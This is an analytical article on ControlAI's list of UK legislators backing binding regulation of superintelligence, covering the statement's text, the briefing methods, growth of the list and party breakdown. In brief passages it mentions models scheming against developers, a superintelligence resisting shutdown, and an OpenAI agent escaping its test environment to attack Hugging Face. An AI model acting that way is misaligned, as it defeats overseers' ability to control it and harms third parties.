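# ControlAI's list of UK parliamentarians who support regulating superintelligence

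## What is the list, and what does a signatory agree to?

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all tasks. Since late 2024 its staff have met British legislators, told them why some leading AI scientists fear that such systems could cause human extinction, and asked them to support a three-paragraph campaign statement. ControlAI lists the names of those who agree on a public page, and by May 2026 it counted 125 of them.

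Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that leaves them free to lobby. Its early work also covered subjects other than superintelligence. *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), its submission to the US government, lists policy recommendations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, criticism of the draft EU AI Act and a campaign on deepfakes.

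Less is public about ControlAI's funding. Its *About Us* page lists nine staff and no donors. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names one backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose work ControlAI wants to restrain, but his stated views are close to the group's. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, he told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that AI training should pause.

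### The page

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page shows the statement's text, followed by the supporters' names, titles and offices. Any MP or peer willing to have their name and face on the page can join by email. In May 2026 the page had 121 entries, but Kim Johnson, a Labour MP, appeared twice, so it listed 120 people. Forty-four were MPs, the elected members of the House of Commons, and 44 were peers, members of the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 were devolved legislators: 16 from the Scottish Parliament, nine from the Welsh Senedd and seven from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Devolved legislators cannot vote on bills at Westminster, where ControlAI wants its law passed.

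The figure of 125 comes from ControlAI, as reported in lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The post, whose authors belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, gives 93 signatories at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures on 5 May 2026. The devolved figure matches the page, but the Westminster figure is five higher than the page's, perhaps because names go up some time after a legislator agrees. In August 2026 ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, put the total at "over 125".

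The page doesn't show when each legislator signed, whether anyone has asked to be removed, or whether everyone listed still holds the office shown. The last uncertainty particularly affects the 32 devolved legislators, because 25 of them come from the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd, which both had elections on 7 May 2026. Early and late signatories very probably agreed to the same statement. BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* quoted its second and third paragraphs in February 2025, when the list had 16 names, and they read the same in May 2026.

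### The three paragraphs

The first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the whole world to give priority to "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". It refers to the extinction statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, so "Nobel Prize winners" was accurate by the time ControlAI began its outreach. The original statement put extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", a comparison that ControlAI's paraphrase leaves out.

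The paragraph reports a warning, so a legislator who believed that Hinton was badly mistaken could still agree that he had given it. US Representative Ted Lieu, by contrast, signed the 2023 sentence himself, and lgonza counts him as the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. Still, few politicians would sign a text that opens with a warning they thought was nonsense. Most signatories probably take the risk seriously to some degree, though the text doesn't specify how seriously.

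In the second paragraph, signatories do speak in their own voice. They credit specialised AI, the kind that advances science and medicine, with boosting growth, innovation and public services, but state that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." This is the strongest claim in the statement, with no "could" or "might" and no exception for systems with good safeguards. But it is conditional on such systems existing, so a legislator who doubts that anyone will ever build one can accept it. It is also about security, which includes threats short of extinction, such as a hostile state building superintelligence first or a system breaking into defence networks.

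How much the claim commits a signatory to depends on the meaning of "superintelligent", which the statement doesn't define. ControlAI's home page defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group's strategy document, refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. One signatory put forward a third definition in a March 2026 amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Miotti, posting on the forum LessWrong as Andrea (2026), quotes it as covering systems that "can autonomously compromise national security" and escape human oversight. The statement's second paragraph is close to a tautology under the amendment's definition. It is nearly one under the home page's definition too, because anything more powerful than every nation is a security problem for all of them. A legislator who instead pictures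 a very good successor to today's chatbots is making a more contestable claim, perhaps without knowing it.

The request is in the third paragraph, which states that the UK can have the benefits of AI and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of binding regulation for "the most powerful AI systems". Binding regulation means legal duties on developers, instead of the voluntary commitments the UK has relied on. The paragraph does not specify what the duties should be, who should enforce them or which systems count as "most powerful".

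### The promise

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, which it won, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". ControlAI's wording follows this promise closely. The government used softer wording in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the session. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The list of bills that accompanied the speech did not include one on AI.

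Neither text proposed to stop AI development, since a promise to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models implies that they will continue. The third paragraph therefore calls for no more than the manifesto on which Labour MPs had just stood for election. A Conservative or Scottish nationalist who signs is holding the government to its word, which is easy for an opposition politician to do.

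More than two years later, ministers had not introduced the bill. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the campaign was still asking the government to deliver on its commitment when the list passed 100 names in December 2025. According to City AM, the technology department answered that existing rules already covered AI and could keep pace with it. By September 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the government's position had shifted slightly. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson conceded the existing framework might not always be enough.

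It did not go as far as a bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a technology lawyer, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position" on copyright. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which falls far short of a ban.

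In October the government came closer to the promise when it added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests and penalise those who refuse. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that Parliament would have about a day to examine the clause. The powers would be binding, but they would reach developers indirectly, through critical infrastructure, and would fall short of the general regime that the manifesto described. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It noted that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

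By December ministers were arguing that they should wait and seek international agreement first, through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a frontier AI law outright. Constantin reports him saying that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models under such a law, that no country could pass one alone, and that independent testing before release should not be a legal duty. This comes close to repudiating what the third paragraph asks the government to honour.

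### Regulation and prohibition

ControlAI wants more than the manifesto offered. Its strategy document calls for bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research. It also proposes licensing advanced AI and requiring companies to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI intends such national laws to lead to a treaty. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* sets out these proposals as legislation for Britain. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, introduced a bill drafted by the group.

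ControlAI doesn't hide any of this from signatories, and the page that lists their names also offers a draft bill to any legislator willing to champion it. But the campaign statement leaves out the prohibition, and the omission looks deliberate when compared with the group's statement for the general public. That statement, *Sign our open statement*, calls on the government to "immediately introduce binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". The legislators' statement uses a milder verb and refers to a promise that someone else has already made.

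ControlAI's descriptions of its supporters vary in how closely they follow the campaign statement. Miotti's post calls them a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", which is a fair paraphrase of the statement's second paragraph. The strategy document describes them as "recognizing extinction risks from AI", and lgonza uses almost the same phrase. That goes further than the first paragraph, in which signatories recognise only that experts have spoken of such risks. A short biography, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, states that the organisation calls for prohibiting superintelligence and, in the next sentence, that over 100 lawmakers support its UK parliamentary campaign. Both sentences are true, but a reader who puts them together will conclude that over 100 lawmakers want a prohibition, which the campaign statement does not support.

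A legislator could sign all three paragraphs without contradiction even if she thought the extinction warnings sincere but overblown and opposed a ban on superintelligence. She might expect an AI far beyond human ability to upset the balance of power between states, and want developers of frontier models to hold a licence, submit to testing before release and report serious incidents. She might oppose a ban because Britain could not enforce one abroad and because she would like a British company to be at the frontier. A colleague who wants superintelligence outlawed immediately could also sign, since a prohibition is a binding regulation. A legislator who thinks that voluntary commitments are enough, or that superintelligence would pose no threat to security, could not sign in good faith.

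Arguably, the first legislator has not thought her position through. If superintelligent systems *would* compromise national and global security, no regulator could responsibly license one, and a licensing regime that always refuses amounts to a ban. ControlAI's own programme includes both licensing and prohibition for roughly this reason. She could reply that the second paragraph describes what happens without rules and the third gives the remedy. The phrase "mitigate the risks" lends that reading some support, because it suggests the risks can be managed. The text does not settle the matter, and a legislator could sign without having considered it.

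Some real signatories sound much like her. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, along with testing and off switches, according to City AM. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) presents Baroness Berger as leading the campaign. She defined success as serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, but did not mention a ban. Other signatories do want a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September 2026 asking Burnham to back Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Several of those Stan names, including John McDonnell and Lord Butler, were on ControlAI's page in May.

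## How were the names gathered, and how fast did the list grow?

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began writing to legislators in late 2024, according to lgonza, and only about three of its staff worked on the UK campaign. The group describes its method as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request for support, a public statement and action in Parliament.

### From cold email to signature

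Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes the early steps in detail in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025). Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed over 70 legislators, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures.

At first she looked for legislators who already had an interest in AI. That was slow and reached few people, so she turned to cold outreach, which worked better than she had expected. She offered a 45-minute briefing and followed up "relentlessly" when nobody answered, because she thought silence from a busy office usually meant the email had been buried. She reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which other colleagues might be interested.

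Legislators had a practical reason to accept, since few of their offices have anyone who can study AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was of little use for anything but recipes.

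She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction when speaking to such an audience. The legislator will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She instead quotes the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of people who signed it, explaining who Hinton and Bengio are and pointing out the heads of the AI companies. She then explains why they are concerned. Developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, so they understand little of how the systems work inside, and they are now building agents that act with little human instruction. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first demonstrate that they are safe. She also brings press articles, opinion polls and experiments in which models schemed against their developers' intentions. She keeps the arguments simple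 because legislators who sign will have to explain the decision to constituents in their own words.

Some legislators objected that company heads were hyping their product to attract investment. García Martínez calls this "a fair concern" but replies that the same warning comes from scientists such as Bengio and Hinton, and from current and former employees of the companies. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some of the employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares. This answers the charge of self-interest well, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects them, and a legislator who knows AI mainly as a speechwriting aid is poorly placed to decide which of the three is right. The briefing also offers arguments, but much of its persuasive force probably comes from the names.

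Other objections were about institutions. One legislator assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks ("That is what boards are for!"). García Martínez suggests replying by asking whether boards always work perfectly.

ControlAI then asks for support. People had told the group at the start that legislators would never back such strong wording. García Martínez gives more weight to signatures than to compliments, because politicians are polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

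Fewer legislators go on to the last two steps, making a public statement and taking action in Parliament. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk, so at most about one signatory in six had made such a statement by May 2026. The action in Parliament was two debates in the Lords and an amendment, and Sobel's bill followed in September.

Members of the public also recruited a few signatories. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and online tools that help them write to their representatives. By lgonza's account, the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. ControlAI says on its home page that legislators support the campaign "in part" because of such messages. On this estimate, the emails led directly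 to 4–8% of the signatures, although they may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a briefing. Most of the emails were sent after mid-2025, so they can't explain the early signatures.

### The count over time

TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* published the first count, 16, on 6 February 2025, together with a poll that ControlAI had commissioned. The only figure for mid-2025 is an estimate of about 25, based on García Martínez's report that one in three of the legislators she had met supported the campaign. The total passed 100 in the second week of December. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Miotti as saying that "more are joining every week". ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers the period to January 2026, gives 110+.

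| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | 16 | TIME |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 25 (estimate) | García Martínez |
| 9 December 2025 | over 100 | Hersey |
| January 2026 | 110+ | ControlAI |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | over 125 | Ahmed |
| August 2026 | over 125 | ControlAI |

The August figure is the latest. Stan reported a September letter supporting Sobel's bill, but that letter was a separate text with a stronger demand, and its signatures don't count toward the list.

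Growth slowed after early December 2025. The list had gained about 75 names since mid-May, or 11 a month, but over the next five months it gained at most 25, or five a month, which is still about one a week, as Miotti had said. The published total barely moved after May 2026, but ControlAI is slow to update its round numbers. Its campaign page still advertised "100+" supporters in May, when it named 120, so the "over 125" published in August could leave out a dozen or more new names. Even if the total had reached 145 by then, the list would have grown half as fast since December as in the seven months before.

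The main cause may be that ControlAI was briefing fewer British legislators. Andrea says it had briefed over 200 legislators in all countries by January 2026, around 50 of them in Canada and Germany, which leaves roughly 150 in Britain. lgonza reports about 160 British meetings by May. If these rough figures are right, the staff held about 70 briefings in the campaign's first six months and only about ten in the first four months of 2026. By then the group was expanding abroad, and it had declared 2026 the year to turn its British support into "concrete policy change". Elections also took up Scottish and Welsh legislators' time that spring. The most receptive legislators may also have already signed, but it's impossible to tell from these counts how much that mattered compared with the drop in briefings.

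### Two conversion rates

The two published conversion rates are García Martínez's figure of one in three, from May 2025, and lgonza's figure of about 48.5%, from May 2026. lgonza counts only legislators who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign before it, which leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting.

ControlAI may have got better at persuading people, but its pitch had probably not changed much. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the sequel García Martínez wrote after doubling her number of meetings, still refers readers to her first account for the "core insights". The two rates may also differ in whom they count, since she describes hers simply as a share of the legislators "we met". Some of those who hesitated in early 2025 had another year to decide. And a backbencher who hears about extinction from an unfamiliar group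 takes less of a risk by signing when a hundred colleagues have already done so.

If 48.5% of ControlAI's roughly 160 briefings, each 45 minutes on extinction risk, produced a signature, they account for about 78 of the 125 names, or fewer if some were with existing supporters. About 47 signatories, more than a third of the list, must then have signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Constituents' emails account for five to ten of these. The rest presumably signed after an email from ControlAI or a request from a colleague. lgonza's statement that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings" is therefore too simple.

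We can't infer from either rate how a typical legislator would respond. Andrea writes that ControlAI began with cold outreach to "all lawmakers". The Westminster and devolved legislatures together have around 1,700 members, so if all of them were invited, about one in ten had a briefing. Those who accepted had spare time, some curiosity about AI or a colleague who recommended the meeting, while anyone who thought the subject absurd could ignore the email. Half of those who take such a meeting is a high share for a small campaign group to sign up, but we shouldn't expect half of the remaining 1,500 to sign if ControlAI managed to meet them. The second rate also has a small bias in the other direction, because it excludes the keenest supporters, who signed before anyone had briefed them.

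### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's post sets the list against eight other British campaigns and compares how many people each recruited, how quickly and with how many staff. It concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history, and that more funding for it would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

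Three of the eight are especially useful for comparison. Zero Hour is a small group that has been asking MPs and peers to back its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth launched The Big Ask in 2005 to call for a binding climate law, and got one in 2008. The table uses lgonza's figures for names, duration and staff, with the ratios recalculated. The second row leaves out the devolved legislators because the other three campaigns counted only members of the Westminster Parliament.

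| Campaign | Names | Duration | Names a year | Parliamentary staff (full-time equivalent) | Names a year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

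The headline rate of 94 names a year is correct for a 16-month period, but December 2024 to 5 May 2026 is closer to 17 months, which gives 88 a year. ControlAI dates its briefings from November 2024, and counting from then gives 18 months and a rate of 83. Leaving out the devolved legislators matters more than these small corrections, because it puts ControlAI, which had recruited only about 35 MPs a year, well behind the People's Pledge, whose 87 supporters were all MPs.

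lgonza's claim that direct briefings produced more endorsements per member of staff than Zero Hour's grassroots method is weaker still. By lgonza's own figures, Zero Hour recruited 22 to 45 people a year per staff member, and ControlAI's 31 is in the middle of that range. Counting only Westminster names, ControlAI is at the bottom of it. The staff numbers are also rough estimates. With four advisers instead of three, ControlAI's rate would fall from 31 to 23, which is also within the range for the People's Pledge.

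Comparing a short campaign with long ones also favours ControlAI. Any campaign recruits its easiest supporters first, and ControlAI's own growth had halved by the time lgonza took the measurement. The Big Ask's 412 names were signatures on an early day motion, which MPs sign to show support for a cause and which lapses at the end of the parliamentary session. The signatures therefore probably came in during the first 18 months, at a rate closer to 275 a year than the comparison's 118. Dividing the number of supporters by the organisation's age makes even less sense for Results UK, a development charity in the comparison that was founded in 1986, because it has had to replace its supporters after every election. ControlAI has yet to go through a general election. The Conservative Environment Network, also in the comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

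lgonza chose the eight for variety and describes all of them as relatively successful, which if anything sets ControlAI a demanding standard. But variety makes some of them hard to use. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors, and Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters.

Comparing ControlAI's list with the councillors' pledge, lgonza puts ControlAI's share at "~8.9% of all parliamentarians". That share implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords together. The 125 names therefore include 32 devolved signatories, but the total leaves out the 279 seats in their legislatures. The share would be about 7.4% if both numbers included the devolved legislatures, or 6.6% if both excluded them. The councillors' pledge reached 6.8% in two months, although this was during a war that had already brought huge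 crowds onto the streets.

lgonza rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high", level with Zero Hour's request that legislators back a specific bill and above the "moderate" rating for the People's Pledge. This is generous. The post itself calls signing an early day motion a low commitment, "essentially adding your name to a list", and ControlAI also asks legislators to add their names to a list, under a text that holds the government to its own manifesto. The word "extinction" in the opening sentence does make it a riskier signature than most, and "moderate" seems about right. Even so, the response was well above the ordinary. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou*, by a charity that tracks what MPs do, reports that the average early day motion now attracts 12 signatures, down from 27, while some of this activity has moved to open letters. ControlAI's page named 44 MPs in May 2026, though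 most motions don't have three full-time staff behind them.

The post also claims that ControlAI began without the advantages that helped the others, such as insiders among its founders, celebrity supporters or existing public sentiment. The claim about insiders seems fair, but the one about public sentiment is doubtful. lgonza credits the People's Pledge with favourable public opinion partly because a YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum. The YouGov poll that TIME published in February 2025, before most signatories had joined, found 60% in favour of outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% in favour of making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Voters had argued about Europe for decades but had hardly begun to argue about superintelligence, so the two majorities weren't equally useful to a campaigner. Still, García Martínez used the polling in her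 meetings and found that it was generally well received.

Some of this generosity may come from the authors' ties to ControlAI, which the post declares. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that was founded with help from ControlAI staff, some of whom are still members. ControlAI supplied part of the data and was able to comment on a draft. Torchbearer Community also lists as one of its achievements a website that helped to send 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI", so the authors were partly assessing a joint project. They published their figures so that others could criticise them, but nobody had left a comment by June 2026.

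The limitations listed in the post include that signatures are not policy, that the data can't separate the method from the skill of the people who used it, and that some legislators might have reached similar views without a briefing. The last is plausible for a former AI minister like Viscount Camrose. But somebody had to write the statement and ask for signatures, and lgonza found no comparable group of legislators in the other countries searched.

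lgonza also counts the meetings that ministers disclosed between October 2024 and December 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 on AI policy, 314 of them at the technology department, where they outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had about one, and none at that department. A meeting with a minister may be about a data centre or a government contract as easily as about regulation, and lgonza accepts that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so no similar count exists for them, but several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI.

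## Who has signed, and who has not?

Labour had more signatories than any other party, with 40 of the 120 people ControlAI named on its page in mid-May 2026. The Conservatives had 21, the Scottish National Party (SNP) 14 and Reform UK none. The page doesn't list parties, so these figures come from matching each name to the party the person sat for. They leave out the five extra Westminster names in lgonza's total of 125.

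### The Commons

The 44 MPs were about one in 15 members of the House of Commons. The table compares each party's number of signatories with the number of seats it won at the July 2024 general election. By-elections and defections have since slightly changed some of the seat totals.

| Party | Signatories | Seats won in July 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| SNP | 5 | 9 | 56% |
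| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| SDLP | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| All others | 0 | 21 | 0% |
| Total | 44 | 650 | 7% |

The Greens, the SNP, Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalists) and two Northern Irish parties, the SDLP and Alliance, won a total of 20 seats, and 15 of those MPs signed. Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats won 604 seats, and 29 of their MPs signed, fewer than one in 20. Near-unanimous agreement is easier to reach in a group of four, which can settle its position in one meeting, and none of these small parties expects to lead a UK government that would have to write the law.

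Labour's 6% slightly understates its support, because ministers can't publicly press their own government to keep a promise. The law allows up to 95 ministers in the Commons, and if we leave out that many, about 8% of the other Labour MPs signed. Some of the 25 Labour MPs who signed were already at odds with the party leadership. Labour suspended John McDonnell in 2024, and Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan in 2025, after rebellions over benefits, though all four were back in the party by the end of 2025. A government whip may well discount a signature from an MP who rebels anyway. But ten of the 25 first entered Parliament in 2024, and most of them have no such history.

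Defeating the government on a bill would take more than 80 Labour rebels, even with every opposition party on their side, so these 25 can't force ministers to act.

The three Conservatives are Sir John Whittingdale, Sir Desmond Swayne and Bob Blackman, who chairs the 1922 Committee, which represents Conservative backbenchers. Wera Hobhouse is the only Liberal Democrat MP on the page, although three of her party's peers signed, including Lord Clement-Jones, who has long spoken for the party on technology.

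A missing name is weak evidence of opposition, because most legislators never had a briefing and some have reasons to avoid campaigns in general. Chi Onwurah, whom MPs chose in 2024 to chair their science and technology committee, is not on the list. A chair who expects to question both ministers and campaigners might prefer not to sign.

### The Lords

Support was much more even across parties among peers, who don't face elections, than among MPs. The 44 signatories were 16 Conservatives, ten crossbenchers (peers who belong to no party), nine Labour peers, three Liberal Democrats, three non-affiliated peers, two bishops and Lord Wigley of Plaid Cymru. The Labour figure includes Lord Cashman, but the party suspended him in 2024 and he may not have been sitting as a Labour peer when he signed. Early in 2026 the Lords had roughly 280 Conservatives, 220 Labour peers, 180 crossbenchers and 80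 Liberal Democrats, so between 4% and 6% of each group had signed. ControlAI's description of its support as "cross-party" fits the Lords better than the Commons, where Labour signatories outnumber Conservatives by eight to one.

Eight of the 44 were hereditary peers, who sat in the House because they had inherited a title. The House of Lords Library, Parliament's research service for peers, counted 85 hereditary members in March 2026. About 9% of them had therefore signed, roughly twice the rate among other peers. The hereditary peers all lost their seats when a new law took effect at the end of the parliamentary session on 29 April, so none of the eight was a member of Parliament on 5 May, the date of ControlAI's total of 125.

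Four of them soon returned, after the government announced life peerages on 12 May for Viscount Camrose, Earl Howe, Viscount Colville of Culross and Lord Ravensdale. Lord Bethell, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Inglewood and Lord Strathcarron did not receive life peerages.

### The devolved legislatures

Devolved legislators signed at a higher rate than MPs or peers. The page listed nine of the 60 members of the old Senedd (15%), 16 of the 129 members of the Scottish Parliament (12%) and seven of the 90 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly (8%). Politicians probably risk less by calling for a law that another parliament would have to pass.

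In Scotland, nine signatories were from the SNP and four from the Greens, who had only seven MSPs when the parliament dissolved. Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats had one each. In Wales, five signatories were from Labour, three from Plaid Cymru and one from the Conservatives. In Northern Ireland, the SDLP and Alliance had three each, and the seventh was Gerry Carroll of People Before Profit. Nobody from Sinn Féin or the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the two largest parties there, had signed.

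Ten of the 25 Scottish and Welsh signatories left office at the elections of 7 May 2026. Twelve of the 16 Scots returned. The four who did not were all from the SNP: Bill Kidd, Gordon MacDonald, Kevin Stewart and Elena Whitham. In Wales, only Heledd Fychan, Peredur Owen Griffiths and Mike Hedges remained. The Senedd also grew to 96 members, so the signatories' share of it fell from 15% to 3%.

Reform UK's absence from the list also became more important that day. The party won 34 seats in Wales, behind only Plaid Cymru, and 17 in Scotland. Very few of its politicians had sat in either chamber while ControlAI was recruiting there, so the lack of Reform names is weak evidence of how the party's new members would respond to a briefing.

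At least 15 of the 120 people have left the seats they held when they signed, or are leaving. They include the four hereditary peers and Lord Browne of Ladyton, who wrote in 2026 that he was retiring from the Lords. At most 105 remain: 44 MPs, 39 peers and 22 devolved legislators. Unless ControlAI had recruited replacements by August, only about 110 of the "over 125 UK lawmakers" on its home page were still lawmakers.

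### Ministers and former ministers

Naomi Long, the Alliance leader, is the only signatory who clearly held government office when she signed. She became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024, before ControlAI's outreach began. Fychan joined the Welsh cabinet on 13 May 2026, when Plaid Cymru formed a government, but her name was already on the list.

No signatory seems to have been a UK minister at the time of signing, and none appears among the ministers Andy Burnham had appointed by 20 July 2026. Two signatories served as ministers under his predecessor, Keir Starmer, after the campaign had started. Anneliese Dodds was development minister until February 2025, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath was an energy minister until May 2025. Both very probably signed after leaving office, since ministers have to defend government policy in public.

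At least 15 of the 44 peers have been ministers in a UK government, as have at least five of the 44 MPs: Dodds, Whittingdale, Swayne, Dawn Butler and Barry Gardiner. One of the peers, Lord Howell of Guildford, was Margaret Thatcher's first energy secretary. Former ministers know how government works and can criticise it without risking a ministerial job, but they no longer make the government's decisions.

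A few signatories speak for their parties. Camrose has been the Conservatives' technology spokesman in the Lords, and Howe has been their deputy leader there. Claire Hanna leads the SDLP, and Liz Saville Roberts leads Plaid Cymru's MPs. All the Labour and Conservative signatories in the Commons are backbenchers.

### What signatories have said

Most signatories have left no public explanation, and those who have spoken at any length give quite different reasons.

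Lord Browne, a Labour peer who was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, is the closest to ControlAI. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he writes that he used to think nuclear war was the greatest danger to humanity and now considers superintelligence a threat on the same scale. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne writes that leading AI scientists now report the opposite, because they have no means of controlling a system more intelligent than people.

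The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scientists in 1945 could answer their physical question with a calculation, and nobody has made an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. We can't infer how likely extinction is from the lack of a known method of control, but that lack is a good reason not to build such a system yet, as Browne argues. In 2025 he joined Hinton, Bengio and over 800 others in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public consents.

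He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. He thinks every government could accept a global ban because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. His argument holds only for governments that share his view of the technology. A government that expected to control superintelligence, or expected a rival to build it regardless, could see a strong interest in building it first.

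Browne and Lord Fairfax also supported ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes, as did Anna Firth, a Conservative who lost her Commons seat in July 2024. The group therefore almost certainly knew a few parliamentarians before its outreach on superintelligence began, so lgonza's claim that it started from "zero contacts" is a slight exaggeration.

Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, agrees with Browne about the danger but starts from a concern about Britain's position in AI. She told Ahmed in July 2026 that the country was "being left behind" and relied completely on American and Chinese models. She wants investment in British AI to secure "even a tiny stake" in the technology. She also fears that companies are racing towards something they admit could threaten humanity. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment that month and attacked another company, Hugging Face, she was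 dismayed at how little coverage it received. She thinks regulation must urgently become global, but accepts that this would be difficult.

Her two aims are compatible if the money goes into specialised AI for medicine or science, which the campaign statement praises. But building a general-purpose rival to free Britain from American models would add another competitor to the race she fears. Browne also appeals to national sovereignty, but concludes that "true AI sovereignty" means keeping humans in control and therefore requires a ban.

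Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, became Britain's first AI minister in 2023. That November he said the government would not legislate on AI in the short term, because heavy rules could hold the industry back. By December 2025 he was calling for binding global rules. He told the Guardian that international work on safety had progressed less than he had hoped, and he mentioned chatbots that had encouraged suicides.

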